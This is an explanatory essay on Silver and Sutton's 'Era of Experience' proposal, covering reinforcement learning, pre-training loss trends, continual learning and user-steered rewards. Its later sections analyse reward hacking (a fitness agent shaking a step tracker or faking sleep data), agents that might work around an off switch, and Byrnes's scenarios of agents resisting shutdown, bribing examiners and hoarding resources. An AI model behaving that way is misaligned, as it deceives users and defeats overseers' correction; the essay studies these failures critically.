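# The Era of Experience: Silver and Sutton's program for AI agents that learn from experience

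## The paper and its case against relying on human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton released the eight-page paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. They predict that AI systems will soon learn mostly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing what follows. The leading systems of the time learned mostly from human data (text, demonstrations and judgements produced by people).

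Silver and Sutton both come from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook of the field with Andrew Barto, and in 1988 published temporal difference learning, one of its basic methods. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes Sutton as a Turing Award winner and Silver as his former PhD student, who led RL research at Google DeepMind. Silver was also first author of the papers on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. By 2026 each had a company pursuing the paper's ideas.

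*The Era of Experience* is a preprint of a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press book. In April 2025, Crouse (2025) described the book as forthcoming in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, and a commentary from February 2026 still listed it as forthcoming.

### Reinforcement learning and language models

Suppose a program tutors one person in Spanish, which is one of Silver and Sutton's examples. The program is the *agent*, and everything outside it, mainly the learner, is its *environment*. Setting a drill on the past tense is an *action*. An *observation* is what the agent receives back, such as an answer, a long pause or a skipped lesson. The *reward* is a number that the agent is trained to increase, perhaps the learner's exam mark. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, given what it has observed.

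The exam may be months away, so the reward alone gives little guidance about whether today's drill helped. A *value function* helps by predicting the reward still to come. If the agent is in situation s and will go on to receive rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the value of s is

v(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If the predicted mark rises after a lesson, the tutor has a reason to give more lessons like it, long before the exam. A *world model* predicts what an action will cause: another drill now, say, and this learner will probably give up for the evening. With a world model the tutor can compare lessons before trying any of them on the learner.

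A large language model (LLM) learns to do the same job differently. Developers first *pre-train* a neural network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting it until it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) as well as it can. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the usual score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The score for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word after the first three. The average of these scores over all the tokens in a test text is the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model with enough Spanish textbooks in its training data can write a decent lesson because it has learned to predict what a teacher would write.

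Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. For the tutor, an experienced teacher might read two proposed lessons and pick one. Silver and Sutton object that the teacher chooses before any learner has tried either lesson. An agent that learns from such choices cannot discover a lesson that works better than teachers expect.

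### Simulation, human data, experience

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into periods. In the era of simulation, RL agents matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess, poker and StarCraft. They learned for themselves what worked, mostly in simulators. They never progressed from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards.

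In the era of human data, a single LLM could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. Silver and Sutton think the field gave up the agent's ability to discover its own knowledge in exchange for this breadth, and they want the era of experience to combine the two. Their chronology sketches how much of the field's effort and computation went into RL over time, but it is not based on measurements.

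Silver and Sutton expect future agents to have four features. An agent will live in one long stream of experience and carry what it learns from month to month, whereas a chatbot mostly starts over with each conversation. It will talk to people but also act directly on its environment, for instance by running code or operating laboratory instruments. Its rewards will come from the measured consequences of its actions rather than from an expert's judgment of them beforehand. It will plan and reason about its own experience, possibly in forms of thought very unlike human language.

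### The argument against human data

The case for leaving human data behind rests on three premises:

1. **The best data is nearly used up.** In mathematics, coding and science, most sources good enough to improve a strong agent have already gone into training or soon will.
2. **Progress is slowing.** Supervised learning from human data, which means learning to reproduce examples that people have supplied, yields less and less when developers use nothing else.
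3. **Discoveries are not in the data.** New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand, so no existing record contains them.

Silver and Sutton conclude that agents need a source of data that improves as they do. They reject any fixed method of generating synthetic data (machine-generated training material) because a strong agent would soon outgrow it. Experience meets the requirement because a more capable agent reaches new situations and learns from them.

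The claims about data supply and slowing progress are empirical and could go out of date. Silver and Sutton call the slowdown demonstrable but cite no measurement of it. The claim about discoveries doesn't have this problem, but it is weaker than it looks, because a model that has learned mathematical reasoning from text might derive a new theorem from what people have already written. To rule this out, Silver and Sutton would need to show that training a model only to match human text does too little to steer it towards correct results that no human has reached. That is plausible, but they don't argue it in detail.

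Silver and Sutton write that imitating humans "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. Because of the words "in isolation", an LLM that learns first from human text and then by trial and error is not a counterexample. Silver and Sutton treat such models as a sign that the transition to the era of experience may already have begun. Anyone who wants to refute their claim with an impressive LLM has to show that imitation alone produced its impressive abilities.

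The qualifier also makes the claim much easier to defend, since by 2025 the leading developers were not relying on imitation alone. Silver and Sutton drop it elsewhere in the paper, writing of RL built around human judgements that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". That is a much stronger claim than their examples can support.

### AlphaProof, AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1

Silver and Sutton's most detailed example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, software that checks every step of a proof. Silver and Sutton say AlphaProof was the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students. So an agent can produce a much larger amount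 of useful training material than people gave it, at least in formal mathematics. Silver and Sutton report no run without the human proofs, so it is unclear whether AlphaProof could have succeeded without them.

AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without copying human games, and found strategies that changed how people play both. This makes it the clearest example of discovery through experience. But a board game has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner. Silver and Sutton concede that agents like AlphaZero did not progress to messier problems.

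DeepSeek-R1 applies the method to language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had already learned from human text and rewarded it for solving problems, without teaching it how. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's description, that the developers "simply provide it with the right incentives" and the model develops its strategies by itself. This is good evidence both that trial and error adds something to imitation and that imitation gives it a starting point.

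All three systems had a goal that a machine could check, whether a valid proof, a won game or a correct answer. No such check exists for the quality of a Spanish lesson. Silver and Sutton hope that measured consequences such as exam results can be used instead, but none of these examples tests that.

### Did pre-training slow down?

Many people agreed with Silver and Sutton about the slowdown when they wrote. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, described a year in which the leading labs had released surprisingly strong small models but no bigger ones that were dramatically better. In January 2025, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw growing evidence that pre-training might be reaching a limit.

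Outsiders had little hard data until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and GPT-4o, a year after GPT-4, about 0.904. Silver and Sutton were therefore broadly right about the period they had in view, at least for OpenAI. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

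Pretraining loss then began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI has since reached a loss of about 0.76. In terms of Raschka's example, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token has risen from roughly 40% with GPT-4 to 47%.

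The significance of the bend is less clear. OpenAI measured loss on a small held-out sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem, and then benefited from two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If so, the acceleration may not last, but the earlier slowdown would also have come from one company's engineering trouble and would be little evidence of a limit in human data.

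Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion as OpenAI's. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), pointed out a steep drop for an unreleased model from November. It also reported a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that people tend to overestimate the computing power used to train the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. So the slowdown premise was reasonable in April 2025 but no longer describes the leading labs.

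Kaplan's essay also contains a point that Silver and Sutton could use. Loss measures a model after pre-training but before any RL, and models with nearly the same loss can differ widely in ability. The figures below come from the Japanese summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Each lab measures loss with its own code, so the loss figures are comparable only between models from the same lab.

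| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering and learned much of that skill through RL. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower on the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch AI dates the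 change on its own index to April 2024, after which the best score grew almost twice as fast as before. Learning by trial and error was thus already driving much of the progress when Silver and Sutton called for more of it. The 2026 bend in OpenAI's loss has no counterpart in the capability indexes, and METR researchers were still trying to explain the mismatch in December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

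It is still unclear whether good human data is running out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every pairing of year-by-year public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the gain from data came from scraping more of the internet and filtering it better, for example with a classifier that predicts which pages will help a model. Developers can evidently keep getting improvements from a stock of text after they have collected most of it. Patel and Han warn that large models may gain less from careful filtering because they have spare capacity for mediocre text.

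Their result also supports the concern about a data shortage, because if data drives pre-training, a real shortage would hurt it. The labs now use synthetic data widely, so a falling loss in 2026 doesn't prove that human text is still plentiful. Patel and Han did not test how far synthetic data can stretch the supply. They have no particular reason to think synthetic data will fail, but if it does, they expect the main source of pre-training progress to stall.

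## How an agent would learn from a continuing stream of experience

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health agent that connects to a user's wearable devices and follows their sleep, activity and diet for many months. If the user wants to get fitter, the agent would learn in a loop:

1. **Sensation.** New data comes in, such as last night's sleep, this morning's heart rate or a message from the user.
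2. **Action.** The agent does something, perhaps suggesting a walk.
3. **Reward.** The agent's reward goes up or down with the user's fitness.
4. **Update.** The agent adjusts its predictions and its policy, then returns to the first step.

In *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview, Sutton says the agent keeps learning from the stream for its whole life. The agent's knowledge is also about the stream, including which events follow which and what happens after a given action. The agent can therefore test what it knows against later experience. If it predicts that an evening walk will add twenty minutes of sleep, it can check the wearable's data by morning, without anyone having to label the data.

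A chatbot aims only for a good result within the current conversation. In a long stream, an agent can accept a worse result now for a better one later. For example, it could suggest a hard training session that spoils the user's sleep tonight but improves their fitness by spring.

Silver and Sutton want agents to act as well as talk. A health agent, for example, could book a gym class through the same website a person would use, or fetch heart-rate data with code. LLMs first learned to use such tools by copying human examples. Later they also learned by running code and observing the result, which is already a form of experience.

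### Four components and a plan

Sutton divides an agent into four parts: the policy, value function and world model introduced above, and *perception*. Perception condenses the stream so far into a *state*, the agent's summary of its present situation. For the health agent, the state might amount to "sleeping badly, getting over a cold, keen to exercise".

A world model lets an agent learn from everything it observes, not just from reward, which is a single number and carries very little information. When Patel asked how reward could teach an agent everything a new employee picks up on the job, Sutton replied that the agent learns from all its sensations. For example, the health agent's reward may barely change for weeks, but every heartbeat it records can correct its model of how exercise affects the user.

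Silver and Sutton describe how the agent could use such a model to decide whether to recommend a local gym or a health podcast. The model predicts how each recommendation would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next. The agent picks the option with the better predicted outcome, observes what happens and corrects the model.

Reasoning LLMs mostly work through problems in human language. Silver and Sutton doubt that this is the most efficient medium for thought, and they worry that a model trained on human reasoning inherits human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on that of 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by testing ideas against the world.

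This is a good argument for experiments, but it doesn't show that the agent has to run them. People can run experiments and add the results to the training data. The case for the agent learning from its own experience is stronger where nobody else is collecting the data, as with one person's sleep. Silver and Sutton allow that an LLM could propose actions during planning or simulate their consequences.

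In 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation for agents that learn this way. Sutton sounded less satisfied in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia. He said the field had no instances of an agent learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned models of games and planned with them, looks like one. Sutton's former student Khurram Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself. A person planning a trip thinks about taking a flight rather than each muscle movement on the way to the airport, and nobody knows how to get an agent to find useful units like that on its own.

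### How a distant goal teaches an early step

Fitness by spring is a long way off, and so is the end of a chess game. Sutton's answer in both cases is temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which the agent learns from changes in its own predictions. After each step it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value it gave the old state, V(s′) is the value it gives the new one, r is the reward in between, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The result, δ, is the TD error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the agent had predicted.

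Sutton's own example is capturing a piece in chess. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so that V is roughly the chance of winning. Before the capture V is 0.50, and afterwards it is 0.60. The game isn't over, so r = 0, and with no discounting γ = 1. Then

δ = 0 + 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

The agent moves its earlier estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the old position rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.51. The positive δ also makes the agent more likely to repeat the move that led to the capture, so it learns from that move perhaps forty moves before anyone wins.

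The capture may have been a trap. If the opponent's reply drops V from 0.60 to 0.40, δ is −0.20, and the estimate for the position after the capture falls to 0.58. The agent will rate that capture slightly lower the next time it considers it. Real wins and losses change the estimates at the end of each game, and over many games their effect spreads back to earlier positions.

A program can learn chess over millions of games, but a user lives through a given spring only once. A world model helps because the agent can also practise on experience the model simulates, as in Dyna, an early reinforcement learning method that Silver and Sutton cite. What the agent learns this way depends on the model being accurate.

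### Why learning would continue in use

Developers normally freeze an LLM's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside the network, before they release it. Sutton and Javed object to this because of their big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Two equally complex systems can't fully model each other, let alone everything else. Any agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation for one user's life will be poor for another's. Since nobody can know beforehand which part of the world an agent will end up in, it has to keep learning after its release.

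An LLM can already learn a user's preferences from its context window, the text it can consult while answering. Javed accepts that this changes how the model behaves, but he thinks some learning has to change the weights. He points to people who lose their internal sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing knowledge that had held for decades. The example shows that deep relearning can be valuable, but not how often a personal assistant would need it.

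The simple approach is to update the whole network after every new example. According to Javed, this badly damages what the network has already learned, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. The same weights serve many purposes, so changing them to learn something new can damage earlier learning. Javed says the coding company Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many users before each update. A health agent for one person has only a single stream of data, so it can't pool data this way.

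Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes. The first is to give every weight its own step size, whereas ordinary training often uses one step size for the whole network. The network would learn which weights should change quickly and which should barely change, so that a new example changes only the right ones. The second is to keep adding random units (artificial neurons) and retain those that prove useful. His published method for this is *continual backpropagation*.

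### What continual backpropagation fixes

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote, tested the second idea. A network loses plasticity when it gradually becomes unable to learn new things. The researchers distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old knowledge.

Continual backpropagation adds one step to ordinary training, which is to occasionally replace units that have little effect on the rest of the network. The algorithm scores each unit by a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It replaces the lowest-scoring unit in a layer by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. New units are exempt from replacement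 for a while. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

Dohare and colleagues ran three main experiments:

- **Telling pairs of images apart.** A network learned thousands of two-way distinctions in sequence, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. Standard training reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it was doing little better than a simple linear network, and at some step sizes worse. Continual backpropagation kept its ability to learn and did best of the methods tested.
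- **Adding new classes.** An 18-layer network began with five types of image and received five more at a time until it had 100. By the end, a standard network trained this way was 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss.
- **A walking robot.** A simulated ant had to relearn its gait every 2 million steps, when the friction of the floor changed. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps. With continual backpropagation and a mild penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving throughout a run of 50 million steps.

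The results are strong evidence that networks trained with standard methods can lose the ability to learn, and that this can be fixed in networks of this size. The penalty on large weights, an old and simple technique, prevented much of the damage on its own, so the new algorithm improves less on the best existing fix than on standard training. In another test, on scrambled images of digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of LLMs too expensive.

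None of this shows that forgetting can be cured. In the experiment with new classes, the researchers kept training on the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. Sutton's remedy for forgetting is mainly the separate step sizes. He and Javed gave no test results for the combination, which they hope to build over the next couple of years. Javed doubts that developers could apply it to an existing LLM, because the network has to learn its step sizes while it learns everything else.

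### Learning from consequences without rewards

Other researchers have tested parts of the program on language models. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025 by researchers at Meta and Ohio State University, addresses the problem that agents often have no reward to learn from. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled it in correctly.

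Their method starts from demonstrations by humans or other experts. At each step of a demonstration, the agent also tries several actions of its own and records what happens. The researchers use these records in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the result of each action, such as the error message after entering an invalid date, and then trains on the demonstrations. In *self-reflection*, the model compares the results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and learns from the explanation.

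They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. All are success rates except the SearchQA result, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Benchmark | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips within limits) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
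| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by searching) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On WebShop, a model trained this way on an eighth of the demonstrations outperformed one that imitated all of them. A comparison suggests that seeing the consequences of actions helped. When the researchers trained the model to prefer the expert's actions to its own without showing it the results, its success rate on WebShop was 53.1%.

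Self-reflection still has the weakness Silver and Sutton see in human data, because the explanation always favours the expert's action. An agent that happened to try a better action would learn to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues then added ordinary RL on three benchmarks that have rewards, and the models with early experience performed better than those that had only imitated experts. RL without any demonstrations performed worst and was unstable.

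Reflection can also help when rewards exist but are rare. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt a task, read the feedback, write down what to change and try again. They then trained the model to produce its successful second attempts on the first try. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle whose rules the model had to work out for itself, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.87 with this method and 0.06 with standard RL using a similar amount of computation. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model improved only from 0.04 to 0.20. Both groups evaluated their models after training, so neither tested whether a model could keep learning while in use.

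### DiscoRL and its audit

People wrote the TD learning rule. DiscoRL, a project whose researchers included Silver and Junhyuk Oh, searched for a better one by computer. The search ran across many environments and produced Disco103, a neural network that determines how an agent should update itself. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, reports that Disco103 beat PPO and set the state of the art on two collections of video games, and that the search took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU v3 processor cores. So experience can improve an agent's learning method as well as its behaviour.

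In a September 2026 audit, Luo examined whether the Disco103 learning rule suits the continuing stream of experience Silver and Sutton describe. The rule keeps an internal memory of the agent's learning so far. Luo switched that memory off, froze it or swapped it between agents in small games. In Catch, where a paddle must catch a falling ball, the intact rule still worked when rewards were multiplied by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. Without its memory, it failed when rewards were much smaller than normal. Handling such different reward scales would be useful in the real world, where one reward might count steps and another hours of sleep.

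Results were mixed in games that never reset. Disco103 scored 0.939 in a continuous version of Catch, while DQN, an older DeepMind algorithm, scored 0.769. In a tracking game, DQN scored 0.964 and Disco103 scored 0.731.

In the most instructive test, Luo reversed the controls of Catch halfway through training. Disco103 led DQN by 0.516 on a measure of performance after the change, but that lead depended on DQN's store of past experiences, which DQN replays as part of its learning. The store held up to 100,000 experiences and the reversal came after about 87,000 interactions, so DQN kept training on experiences from the old controls. DQN led by 0.090 when Luo cut its store to the size of Disco103's, and by 0.315 when Luo kept the large store but emptied it at the moment of the change.

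Disco103 thus seemed to adapt well because its rival was held back by outdated memories. The result also points to a drawback of the usual remedy for forgetting, which is to keep replaying old data. A health agent that replays old data will remember last year's lessons, but it may be slow to notice that the user has changed jobs and now sleeps during the day.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

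Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised a $1.1 billion seed round in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. It was Europe's largest seed investment ever. Oh joined to run reinforcement learning, which Kahn takes as a sign that Ineffable will automate part of that research. Google Cloud is to supply computing power on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

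Sutton left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to start Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He and his co-founder, Javed, plan to begin with a handful of people who already share their views, and they expect their systems to perform worse than today's at first and better later.

Oak Lab's long-term target is a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton's supporting calculation assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which is a 100-fold improvement in ten years. To reach 20 watts by then, Oak Lab would need an agent that runs on 2,000 watts today. Reaching it in five years would require one that runs on 200 watts today, because efficiency would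 improve only tenfold.

The companies may also disagree about where an agent should get its experience. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia describes an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it", with no pre-training or imitation. That sounds like simulation, but the description comes from an investor, not from Ineffable, and Sequoia doesn't say who or what would build the world.

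Sutton and Javed think human-built simulators are the wrong basis for an agent's learning. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any program that generates it will simulate a tiny world, without the wear in a robot's motors or the thoughts in another person's head. Javed objects that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. A company that wanted to train a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, would need experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it, unless the drone could learn from its own flights.

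Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, replied that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adapted them to real roads. Javed answered that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the differences between the simulator and the road. He wants agents to build their own simulators, which would be world models that they correct from experience.

The self-driving example shows that an imperfect simulator can be very useful, at least when people are willing to maintain it. Sutton and Javed's objections apply more strongly to an agent meant to learn anything anywhere. They also go further than Sutton's paper with Silver, which rejects only *fixed* methods of generating data and accepts measurements from a materials simulator as a source of reward. Javed is more permissive about pre-training, accepting it as long as the model keeps learning afterwards,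 whereas Sequoia says Ineffable will do without it.

Neither approach has much public evidence supporting it yet. Kahn's September article covers Ineffable's staff and funding and mentions no research results. In their Sequoia interview, Sutton and Javed described plans and earlier work but no experiments from Oak Lab.

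## Rewards steered by the user as a route to alignment

An agent that learns from experience learns to get more reward, so its behaviour depends on what the reward measures. Silver and Sutton prefer a *grounded reward*, which measures what the agent's action led to. In their example, someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the proposed recipe before anyone has baked it makes a *prejudgement*.

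An expert who reads a cake recipe and a person who eats the cake both give opinions, but only the eater's opinion is a consequence of following the recipe. If an odd recipe makes a good cake, the agent can learn that from the eater, whereas the expert might have rejected the recipe on paper. Silver and Sutton treat the user as part of the agent's environment, and point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience. Other grounded signals, such as carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on global warming, require no opinion.

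A grounded signal can still be a bad measure of what someone wants. A person's report of how a cake tasted doesn't measure the effects of eating such cakes for a year. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes "likes", profit and exam results, which are all equally grounded, so someone or something has to choose among them.

### From a fixed reward to an adjustable one

In 2021 Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed in "Reward is enough" that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal requires many skills in a complex world. An agent rewarded only for a shop's profit, for example, might have to learn to forecast demand, bargain with suppliers and write to customers.

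The hypothesis concerns what an agent could learn to do, and doesn't imply that the agent would do what a particular user wants. For example, an agent trained only to raise a shop's profit has no reason to teach anyone Spanish. Silver and Sutton accept that a single fixed reward signal does not seem to suit a general assistant, because people must be able to steer it towards whatever they want.

Silver and Sutton propose making the reward function a neural network. It would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, including the user's stated goal, and output a single number. For "improve my fitness", the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be an exam result. Users would also give feedback, such as how satisfied they are, and developers would use it to tune the network. A little human data could then guide a great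 deal of autonomous learning.

Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*, meaning two nested learning loops, but give no equations. The following is a reconstruction. Let φ be the reward network's adjustable weights, xₜ everything the agent has received from the user and the environment by step t, and fₜ the user's feedback at that step. The inner loop finds the best policy for the current reward function:

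π_φ = argmax_π E[r_φ(x₁) + γr_φ(x₂) + γ²r_φ(x₃) + …]

The outer loop looks for the reward function whose policy earns the best feedback:

φ* = argmax_φ E[f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …], with the agent following π_φ

Here argmax means "the choice that maximizes the quantity after it". In practice neither loop would finish, because the reward function would change while the agent was still learning.

A footnote in the paper describes the scheme another way, with the user's feedback as the agent's only real objective and r_φ as an *intrinsic reward* that the agent constructs to guide itself. The nesting matters for safety because an agent trained directly on approval has a reason to influence the person who gives it. In the nested version, the policy is trained on heart rate and sleep, and approval affects only the choice of reward function. Even so, if a reward function produced an agent that flattered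 users into giving good ratings, the outer loop would favour that function.

### A fitness agent that cheats

Suppose the reward network scores steps, sleep and heart rate from 0 to 1 and adds them with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (these numbers are invented). The agent can coach the user honestly, or it can get someone to attach the step tracker to a machine that shakes it. It could also fake the sleep reading.

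| Behaviour | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after the user objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest exercise | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Shaken step tracker | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Faked sleep reading | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

At first, shaking the tracker earns more reward than honest exercise, so the inner loop teaches the agent to shake the tracker. When the user finds out and complains, the outer loop changes the weights to 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Honest exercise now earns 0.60 and shaking the tracker earns 0.55. So far the scheme has worked as Silver and Sutton intend.

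But the new weights make it worthwhile to fake the sleep reading, which was the worst option before. User feedback can correct only the failures that affect what the user reports. If the user notices the faking too, the outer loop can correct it. If they see only a chart of excellent sleep, they may report that they are very satisfied, and the outer loop will then reinforce the cheating.

### The paper's own safety case

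Silver and Sutton say that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, so they require more trust. Agents that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. The paper mentions job losses as well.

Two of the three possible benefits that Silver and Sutton set against these risks come from an agent's ability to adapt. An agent can adjust to a change such as a pandemic or a broken piece of hardware, where a fixed system might carry on as before. It could also notice that its behaviour is distressing people and change it. But an agent that can work around broken hardware may also be able to work around an off switch.

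People can also correct a bad reward function by trial and error. Silver and Sutton argue that in the well-known thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, signs of human concern would change the reward function before that happened. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. They concede that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

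The last benefit is that physical experiments take time, which "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Trials of an AI-designed drug, for example, can't finish overnight. The argument is reasonable for medicine but much weaker for software and mathematics, where a computer can run the experiment and check the result. Neither AlphaProof's proofs nor the search that produced Disco103 had to wait for anything in the physical world. Computing power still limits this kind of work, but slow physical trials restrain research on AI algorithms less than most other activities.

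### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of RL agents, published a long reply in April 2025, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will be built around RL, but thinks the proposed reward scheme would produce agents that are callously indifferent to people and cooperate only while it suits them.

Part of Byrnes's case concerns *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not want. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Byrnes's examples include the shaken step tracker. A more capable fitness agent could force the user to exercise indefinitely and stop them from switching it off. A Spanish tutor with a five-year goal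 could bribe the examiner, or gather money and computing power around the world in case they helped.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure, in which an agent learns aims that match the reward in training but diverge from it in new situations. It can happen because the agent judges a plan by its value function, which is only a learned estimate of reward. Byrnes gives the example that many people avoid an addictive drug, even though taking it would feel rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the reward. To the designer of the reward, these people would be agents that have learned to evade it.

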